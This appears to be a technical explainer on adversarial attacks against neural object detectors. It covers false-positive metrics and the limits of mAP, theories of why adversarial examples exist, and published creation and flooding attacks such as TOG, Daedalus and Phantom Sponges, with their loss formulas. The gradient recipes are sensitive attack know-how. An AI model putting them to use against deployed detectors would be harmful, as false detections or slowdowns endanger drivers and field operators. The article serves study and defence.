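# Adversarial examples against object detectors: how small input changes cause false detections, and how far the results carry to the battlefield

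## What does an object detector do, and what counts as a false positive?

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and names them. Almost all detectors today are neural networks, trained on many thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, security cameras use them to find people, and European defence companies are testing them on footage from drones and vehicles.

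An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong answer. An object detector can miss an object, mislabel it, or report one that is not there. A false positive is roughly the last of these errors. For example, a car might brake for a person who isn't there, or an operator might examine a "tank" that turns out to be a shed. The exact definition is wider and depends on how the detector produces its bounding boxes.

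### From image to boxes

A classifier computes one score per class and gives the whole image the label with the highest score. A detector cannot work this way because an image may contain any number of objects. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the correct answer for an image with J objects as J rows of five numbers: two for the position of a box, two for its height and width, and one for the class. The detector also gives each box it predicts a confidence score between 0 and 1.

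YOLOv3 (short for "You Only Look Once") is a good example because it is among the detectors used most in attack studies. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) built it on a network of 53 convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger shapes. The network produces grids of numbers, called features, in which each cell describes one region of the image and its surroundings.

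The network predicts candidate boxes from these features. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, it uses three grids, of 13 by 13, 26 by 26 and 52 by 52 cells, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024). The coarser the grid, the larger the objects it is meant to detect. The network predicts three boxes per cell by shifting and stretching preset shapes called "anchors". That makes 3 × (169 + 676 + 2,704) = 10,647 candidates for every image of this size, whatever it shows.

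In the version for COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes in use, each candidate has 85 numbers. Four describe the box, one scores whether the box holds any object (the objectness), and the other 80 are class scores. Implementations commonly multiply the objectness by the class score to get the confidence, then drop every box whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

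Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest box left. It does not remove a lone false box in an empty part of the scene, because no higher-confidence box overlaps it.

### The families in use

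YOLOv3 is a one-stage detector, meaning it scores a dense grid of candidates in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that probably contain an object, then classify and adjust only those regions. A third family, transformer detectors, uses attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the image influence every other part. The first of these, DETR (2020), starts from a fixed number of learned "object queries", each of which produces either one box or a "no object" result. Training matches every real object to exactly one query, so DETR doesn't need non-maximum suppression. DETR was slow to train, but according to *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, Deformable DETR sped up training about tenfold, and RT-DETR then made the design fast enough to run in real time.

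Researchers still compare all three families in 2026. *TriCCOT* (2026), which proposes a detector for use on board spacecraft, tests Faster R-CNN, two light one-stage models and RT-DETR on aerial images, and RT-DETR performs best overall. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the YOLO line as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. This is a vendor's view, since Jocher, Qiu and colleagues work for the company that publishes YOLO26, but the choice of models in defence research also suggests that YOLO is widely used. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compares six YOLO versions and two DETR variants on non-public images of military vehicles and people, and RT-DETR again has the highest overall score.

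The families are also becoming less distinct. By default, YOLO26 now works without non-maximum suppression and returns at most 300 boxes per image. Users who want slightly higher accuracy can switch to a second output with 8,400 candidates, which still uses non-maximum suppression.

### When is a box wrong?

A predicted box almost never matches the hand-drawn one exactly, so evaluators need a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. The most common cut-off is 0.5, which is the IoU of two equal squares when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

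The overlap rule can be too strict as well as too lenient. Liezenga and colleagues found cases in which the hand-drawn box around a tank included the gun barrel and the predicted box did not. This reduced the overlap even though the detector had found the tank, and they doubt that the difference matters to a soldier.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a false positive as a box above the confidence threshold that either overlaps no real object of the class by more than 0.5 or overlaps an object that a better-fitting box already accounts for. The count therefore includes duplicates and badly placed boxes as well as boxes where there is no object. Boxes centred on a pedestrian but of the wrong size are classed as scale errors, and boxes that overlap one loosely as localisation errors. The rest are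 "ghost detections", unrelated to any pedestrian, which Feifel and colleagues regard as the most disruptive kind for an automated car.

TIDE, a widely used diagnostic toolkit, classifies errors in a similar way. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists TIDE's six error types: wrong class, poor placement, both at once, duplicate, background (a box on nothing of interest) and missed object. By "false alarm", most people mean a background error or a ghost, but a total count of false positives can consist largely of other errors.

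Three simple ratios follow from the counts. Suppose 100 images contain 200 vehicles, and a detector reports 180 boxes, of which 160 are right.

- Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right: 160 / 180, or 0.89.
- Recall is the share of real objects found: 160 / 200, or 0.80.
- False positives per image is 20 / 100, or 0.2.

All three measures depend on the confidence threshold. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) writes false positives per image as fppi(c), a function of the threshold c. Lowering c makes the detector find more pedestrians and raise more false alarms. Precision also depends on how common the targets are, so the same detector has lower precision when they are rare. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working point for a real system, which means one false box per second on average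 for a camera that delivers ten images a second.

Some attack studies instead report a false positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. This rate is hard to define for a detector, because a true negative would be a place where the detector correctly reported nothing, and an image has no natural number of such places.

### Why mAP can hide false alarms

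Detection accuracy is usually reported as mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, evaluators sort all the boxes of one class by confidence, then calculate precision and recall after each box in the list. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. The COCO version also averages over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. By that measure, YOLOv3 scored 33.0 in 2018, while the largest model in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4. Nguyen and colleagues found that attack studies mostly test detectors of YOLOv3's generation, so much of the evidence on attacks concerns models that are much less accurate than current ones.

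mAP summarizes ranking quality well but is close to useless for counting false alarms because, as Redmon and Farhadi complain, "all that matters is per-class rank ordering". *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a detector makes ten predictions for ten objects and one prediction is false. If the false one has the highest confidence, precision never gets above 0.9, recall ends at 0.9, and the average precision is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the false one has the lowest confidence, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, and the average precision is 0.9, the same as it would be without the false box. Adding a hundred more false boxes at the bottom of the list would not lower it either.

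Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, measured the effect of the confidence threshold by running each of several real detectors on 5,000 COCO images at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.05. They counted a box as a false positive if their matching procedure could not pair it with an object.

| Detector | Threshold | mAP (%) | False positives | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
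| YOLOv3 | 0.5 | 29.7 | 7,728 | 1.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.05 | 30.1 | 50,074 | 10.0 |
| SSD-300 (one-stage) | 0.5 | 15.0 | 4,746 | 0.9 |
| SSD-300 (one-stage) | 0.05 | 19.3 | 324,067 | 64.8 |
| Faster R-CNN (strongest version tested) | 0.5 | 37.4 | 20,444 | 4.1 |
| Faster R-CNN (strongest version tested) | 0.05 | 39.0 | 130,009 | 26.0 |

Every detector's mAP rose at the lower threshold, because a few of the extra boxes were correct and the many false ones ranked too low to reduce the score. YOLOv3 gained 0.4 points while producing more than six times as many false positives. Designers have an incentive to exploit this. Jena and colleagues point out that DETR gains two points of mAP if it replaces each "no object" prediction with the second most likely class, and so reports 100 objects in every image.

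mAP has the same limitation in attack studies. If an attack adds dozens of false boxes that all score below the genuine ones, mAP barely changes, even though an operator using a low threshold would see the false boxes on screen. A reader also cannot tell from a large drop in mAP alone whether the detector missed objects, mislabelled them or reported extra ones. The useful measure for false detections is the number per image at a stated threshold, with and without the attack.

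### How far is a background box from the threshold?

A network outputs an unbounded number, the log-odds, which the logistic function converts to a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). For simplicity, this example treats the confidence as a single such output. A patch of background that the detector scores at 0.20 has log-odds of −1.39. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to −0.85, so raising the log-odds by 0.54 is enough to make the detector report an object there. A candidate at 0.01 would need an increase of 3.75. Pushing a confidently detected object from 0.90 to below the threshold requires lowering its log-odds by 3.04, and the attacker has to do the same to every other candidate on that object that would otherwise pass.

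Creating a false box anywhere in an image can be easier than hiding a particular object, because only one of YOLOv3's 10,647 candidate boxes has to cross the confidence threshold. If each false box comes from one candidate, a detector that stays at 0.1 false positives per image can wrongly accept only about one candidate in 106,000.

The number of candidates near the threshold depends on the image and the model. In figures from Hall and colleagues, YOLOv3 produced roughly eight more false boxes per ordinary photograph at a threshold of 0.05 than at 0.5, even after non-maximum suppression. Some of these will have been duplicates or loosely fitting boxes rather than detections where there was no object, but near misses are clearly not rare. Tiny changes to the pixels can move scores across gaps of this size.

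### What attackers want and what they know

Attacks on detectors have three main aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, typically by lowering the objectness or class scores of every candidate box on it. A misnaming attack leaves the box in place but changes the class. A creation attack makes the detector report an object that does not exist by raising the scores of candidate boxes. Nguyen and colleagues call these vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication. There is less research on creating false positives than on hiding objects. Of the 23 attack methods listed in their survey, eleven can hide objects and only three have fabrication as a stated aim, though a fourth floods the detector with phantom boxes to slow it down.

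In each case the attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the perturbation, or change to the input, that brings the detector's output closest to the desired error. How well this works depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how each pixel influences each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither, but can send in images and observe which boxes come back, or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. In intermediate cases the attacker knows, say, the type of network but not its training data. White-box results show what is possible in principle and tend to be the most impressive in a paper.

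### Three things that are easy to confuse

The classic adversarial example is an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker may alter the whole image but must keep each change below a small limit. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, describe these digital attacks as taking place after the camera, when somebody changes the pixels of an existing picture. Such faint patterns are hard to use in the real world because a camera does not capture them clearly.

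An adversarial patch covers a limited area, but within that area the attacker can use any colours, and people can see it plainly. It can be printed and stuck on a wall or a vehicle, so it can change the scene before the camera takes the picture. Any patch also covers something up or adds a conspicuous object, which may cause detection errors whatever its pattern. A careful experiment therefore includes a control patch of the same size that is blank or has a random pattern.

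False positives can also come from unplanned changes, such as snow, glare, an odd viewing angle or a type of vehicle that was not in the training images. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Distribution shift can cause many false positives without anyone having searched for a pattern that triggers them, so a false alarm in the field does not prove that there was an attack.

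## Why can a very small change to an image alter a model's answer?

Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers. They are still easiest to understand there, because a classifier has no bounding boxes or thresholds to keep track of.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. The search adjusted all the pixels together over many small steps. The changed photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, looked the same as the originals to a person, but the network labelled them "ostrich".

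Two other results suggested that the finding was not peculiar to one network. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the computed changes cut accuracy to 0%, while far stronger random noise left it at 51%, so the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. The changed images also often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training images, which was the first evidence of transfer.

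### How small is small?

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, each usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most studies rescale these to run from 0 to 1 and set a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much an attacker may change any one number. With ε = 8/255, for example, the attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8 on the original scale. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit.

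The main alternative, the ℓ2 limit, caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of such an image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, more than three times that limit.

Both limits only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Shifting a sharp photograph sideways by one pixel exceeds the ℓ∞ limit at every strong edge, though hardly anyone would see the difference. An adversarial patch also exceeds it, so results under these limits do not cover patches.

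### One step along the gradient

The original search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each input value, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The method moves each value up or down by the full ε, using only the sign of its gradient entry. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

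A single step is often enough to change a model's answer. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of the test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. On ImageNet, they changed a network's answer with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that networks behave too much like simple linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and that the attacker may change each value by 2/255, or about 0.0078.

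- If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, all the effects add up. The score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.
- If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical change is √150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003.

Both changes are equally large at every pixel, but the first moves the score 388 times as far as the random one. If the score is a log-odds, an increase of 1.18 raises a confidence of 0.20 to 0.45, which would put a background box above a threshold of 0.30. The random change leaves the confidence at 0.20. Attacks on detectors use gradients in the same way, but on the scores of candidate boxes.

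This arithmetic explains why the change can be invisible and why random noise of the same strength does so little. It also predicts that very simple models should be vulnerable, and they are. A linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked it with ε = 0.25. (That is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.)

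However, the example takes the size of the weights as given. If the weights shrank in proportion as the number of inputs grew, a larger image would be no easier to attack than a small one. The example also does not explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns. Finally, a deep network is not linear, so the gradient at the original image may not accurately predict how the output changes a short distance away.

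### Many steps, and training against them

Attackers can deal with that last problem by recalculating the gradient as they go. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

where L is again the loss, α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π (the "projection") pulls any value that has strayed outside the limit back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label steps downhill on the loss for that label instead.

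PGD cannot guarantee that it finds the worst possible change. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From these results, they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better.

They also used PGD as a defence. In adversarial training, each training step first searches for a damaging change to the image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed version. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, with both attacks at ε = 8/255. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness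 by about ten percentage points.

Training on random noise protects a model much less than training on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of the same maximum size as the attack's, it still got 86% to 90% of attacked images wrong. Training on one-step adversarial examples cut the error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

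*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against a strict form of Goodfellow's linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the output is an exactly linear function within each small region of possible images, and the slope changes at the border with the next region. If strict linearity were the cause, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different ones, and that the output is considerably more non-linear along the attack direction than along a random direction.

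The strict version therefore fails, but a looser one survives. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are closer to ordinary images than we should expect, given how often classifiers fail under random noise. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies of an image wrong, where the noise has standard deviation σ per value. If the border between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error lies at the distance

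d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much farther away, at 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54. A model that makes one mistake in a hundred at distance 5.54 should thus have a mistake waiting at 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with what PGD found on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images fell near the predicted line. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest error with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. However, an attack free to pick any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the distance for a single label can badly overstate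 how safe an image is. These results are compatible with the evidence against strict linearity, because a border made of many small facets can still be nearly flat on a larger scale.

The link to noise has exceptions. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes without becoming more accurate on noisy images, and adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network less accurate on images with simulated fog or low contrast.

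Neither account explains what the perturbation contains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it contains real information about the classes, in a form that people do not use. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

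A small example shows why training would pick up such features. Suppose a classifier uses two independent measurements of an image. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They are equally informative because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first and 20 for the second. A typical cat then scores 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2. Lowering the second measurement by just 0.1 reduces that score to zero, and any further reduction makes the answer "dog". The classifier is using its data well, but it is vulnerable because the second measurement is reliable enough to get a large weight and faint enough for a small change to reverse it.

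To test whether real images have such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network gave it a different, randomly chosen label. They then put the perturbed images into a new training set under those wrong labels, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A fresh network trained only on this set learned enough from the perturbations to classify 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

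Some of the accuracy might come from ordinary visible features that shifted slightly towards the new labels, and Gabriel Goh showed that this leak can account for a small part of it. A second version of the experiment guards against this by always moving a class to the same wrong label, so that all dogs become, say, cats. Any visible dog features the new network learns will then mislead it on the test, yet it still reached 43.7% accuracy.

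In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, even with a different architecture. This is evidence against the view that the network's linear design alone causes the vulnerability.

The relabelling experiment also counts against the view of Ford and colleagues, who disagreed with Ilyas and colleagues and saw nothing special about the errors PGD finds except that they are close to the original image. If that were all, a network trained on the perturbed pictures should have learned nothing useful about real ones. The noise formula is still a good estimate of how far away the errors are. Shared features also help explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data rely on similar faint patterns. When Ilyas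 and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, those that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by attacks computed on the original network.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn anything useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how strange the features are, arguing that many respond to small patterns that occur together with visible ones, and others to artefacts of the dataset.

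The explanations probably cover different parts of the problem. Many small effects can add up in a high-dimensional image, and training can lead networks to rely on faint patterns. Some errors are quirks of a single model. The difference matters to an attacker without access to the target model, because an attack that exploits features shared between models should transfer much better than one that exploits a quirk.

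### Confident labels for images of nothing

The attacks described so far change the label a model gives a real object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started without an object and searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. These "fooling images" are the classifier's equivalent of a detector's false positive.

The main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's scores. It made random changes to a population of images and, for each class, kept the image with the highest score so far. In one version, every pixel could change independently, which produced images resembling television static. In the other, a small formula generated the whole image, which tended to produce symmetry and repeated shapes.

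Both versions quickly produced unrecognisable images that an MNIST network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The static was less effective on ImageNet, where its median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, though it passed 99% for 45 classes. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. Many contained a distinctive element of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, without the object itself. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence a little, which suggests that the network was adding up local evidence and making little use of the overall shape.

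The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the borders between classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" may extend far beyond anything that resembles a baseball, and an image deep inside that region can get a very high score for that class. Training does not require the score to fall as images become less like real photographs.

Some fooling images worked on more than one network. AlexNet, an older design, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Even against the averaged scores of three different networks, the algorithm found images above 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

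Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune then retrained the networks with an added class for fooling images. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but on MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining brought no improvement.

Detectors are only partly comparable to the original ImageNet classifier, which had to divide 100% among its 1,000 classes and had no label for "none of these". A detector learns from large areas of background to report nothing there, which resembles the retraining that helped on ImageNet. Fooling images show that a model can give a high confidence score without a recognisable object, but they do not measure how often a detector will report an object that is not there.

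### How robust are classifiers in 2026?

Many early defences seemed to work only because they were tested against weak attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes white-box and black-box methods. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255 of its range. One model classified 48.4% of the images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

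*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. For each category, the table shows the most robust model and the best ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Best ordinary model, unaltered (%) |
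|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

Mądry's network scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 in 2017 at the same 8/255 limit. The best result has since risen by almost 30 points, even though the test is now harder. An attacker can still make the top ImageNet model fail on 38% of images with changes of at most four brightness steps. That figure includes the 21% of images the model gets wrong without any attack.

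Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary models are ahead partly because they have better architectures and additional training data, but when Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average. A similar loss in a detector could mean more errors when nobody is attacking it.

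The newest model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison dates from 2024, which suggests that progress on the leaderboard has slowed, or at least moved elsewhere. Protection against one kind of change carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models from a March 2026 snapshot under several kinds of limit and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A good rank under the 8/255 limit is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a different kind of attack, such as a printed patch.

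## How do attacks make a detector report objects that are not there?

Digital attacks on detectors take the same gradient steps as attacks on classifiers but use a different loss. Most of them assume that the attacker knows the model's weights.

### One loss, two directions

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds its attacks from the loss used to train the detector. In YOLOv3, this loss has separate terms for whether a candidate holds an object, where its box lies and which class it belongs to. An attacker can choose the terms that suit the attack's goal and replace the correct answer with a false one.

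The simplest creation loss uses only the objectness scores. Suppose the attacker sets the correct answer to "no objects at all". The objectness loss is then

L(x, ∅) = −Σᵢ ln(1 − Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the objectness of candidate i and the sum runs over all candidates. The loss is close to zero when every candidate looks like background, and it grows as candidates look more like objects. A hiding attack moves the image downhill on this loss. A creation attack moves it uphill:

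xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, ∅))]

The step size α and the projection Π work as in PGD. This is the version in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a larger study by the same group. For a misnaming attack, they keep the original boxes as the target but assign each object a wrong class, then change the image to reduce the full loss.

The creation loss acts most strongly on candidates that already look a little like objects. If Cᵢ is the logistic function of a log-odds zᵢ, the slope of −ln(1 − Cᵢ) with respect to zᵢ is Cᵢ. The slope for a background candidate with an objectness of 0.20 is therefore 20 times the slope for one at 0.01, so candidates already close to the detection threshold tend to cross it first.

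This loss leaves the class of the false object to chance. An attacker who wants class k in a particular set of candidates S can instead move downhill on

L = −Σᵢ∈S (ln Cᵢ + ln pᵢₖ)

where pᵢₖ is the score of candidate i for class k. Both scores have to be high: an objectness of 0.9 with a class score of 0.3 gives a confidence of only 0.27.

In the larger study, ten steps of the creation attack with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) cut YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 0.25 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. The number of reported boxes rose steeply. Chow and colleagues define the success rate of a creation attack as the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than before. One extra box is enough, even a duplicate on a real object, so the rate is a poor guide to how many false objects an operator would see.

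Attacks can also create false objects without being designed to. Chow and colleagues ran a general version of the attack, in which any kind of error counts as success, against Faster R-CNN. In three of their four example images, the detector reported false objects and missed all the real ones. In the fourth, a picture of two cats, it reported no objects.

The perturbation can also be confined to a small part of the image. The DPatch attack pastes a square of perhaps 40 by 40 pixels into the picture and makes the detector report objects at the patch or elsewhere.

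### Boxes too small to remove

Non-maximum suppression deletes most overlapping boxes, which limits what an attacker gains by raising many scores at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) got around this in *Daedalus* by shrinking the boxes.

Two square boxes with sides of s pixels, one shifted sideways by d pixels, have an IoU of (s − d)/(s + d). In YOLOv3's finest grid, neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. Two 80-pixel boxes centred on neighbouring cells have an IoU of 72/88, or 0.82, so non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.45 deletes one of them. If both boxes shrink to 16 pixels, the IoU falls to 8/24, or 0.33, and both remain.

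For each candidate in the classes under attack, the Daedalus loss adds two terms:

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first pushes the confidence towards 1, and the second shrinks the box. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the overlap between every pair of boxes directly. This took about 40 minutes per image, compared with 22 for the loss above, and succeeded less often at the more demanding settings.

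Even at the weakest attack setting, at least 90% of the boxes YOLOv3 reported were false, and at stronger settings the share reached 99.9%. Wang and colleagues call this share a "false positive rate", but it is one minus the precision. The mAP fell from between 45% and 59% to 17.8% or less. The samples were small, with ten images for most settings and 100 for two.

The attack is designed to keep the perturbation small but sets no fixed limit on its size. At the strongest setting of the main version, it succeeded on only four of ten images, and the average perturbation was about 110 times as large as at the weakest setting. The highest figures are therefore not evidence of what a barely visible change can do. The 90% figure is better evidence because it comes from the weakest setting.

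Wang and colleagues also tried soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes without deleting them. It did not stop the attack on the one image they tested.

### Flooding the detector until it slows down

False boxes also increase computing time. A YOLO network needs the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, but non-maximum suppression takes longer when more candidates pass the confidence threshold. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used this to slow down YOLOv5, a later version of YOLO.

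Shapira and colleagues use a loss with three parts. The first raises the confidence of candidate detections that are below the threshold, and stops once they reach it. The second shrinks the boxes so that fewer are removed for overlapping. The third rewards keeping the original detections in place, which makes the attack harder to notice. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, from 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others, with a confidence threshold of 0.25.

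| Pattern | Candidates above the threshold | Time for non-maximum suppression (ms) | Original objects still found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 | 100 |
| ℓ2 limit 30, keeping original objects | 9,000 | 13 | 77 |
| ℓ2 limit 70, ignoring original objects | 19,200 | 37.1 | 18 |

If the image measures 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size for YOLOv5, a limit of 30 allows a typical change of about 7 brightness steps out of 255 per value, and a limit of 70 allows about 16. Random noise of the same size slightly shortened the processing time, so the slowdown came from the computed pattern.

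In the worst case, the procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of candidates, not factorially as Shapira and colleagues say, because it compares each pair of boxes at most once. There are 3,160 pairs for 80 candidates and about 40 million for 9,000. The measured time grew far less than the number of pairs, presumably because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once.

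On 15 video clips, the stronger pattern increased the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. A car at 50 km/h moves 35 centimetres between frames at the higher rate and 87 centimetres at the lower.

Up close, a pattern computed for the class "car" looks like thousands of tiny cars. The version that preserves the original detections puts phantom objects near the sides of the image, because real objects in driving scenes tend to be near the middle. It worked less well on the more varied photographs of Pascal VOC, where only 3,000 candidates passed the threshold.

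*Overload* (2023) also found that the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression mostly determines the running time. Its attack targets areas of the image where it can activate more boxes, and it needs less computation and memory than earlier attacks.

A system can limit the delay by stopping work on a frame after a set time, but the attacker has still interrupted detection. Capping the number of candidates also limits the delay, though it may discard real objects. Detectors that work without non-maximum suppression, such as YOLO26 in its default mode, should avoid this slowdown, but they can still report false objects.

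### A chosen object in an image that lacks it

An operator who sees a screen full of tiny boxes knows that something is wrong. One plausible false object is less conspicuous, but the attacker has to control its class and preferably its position.

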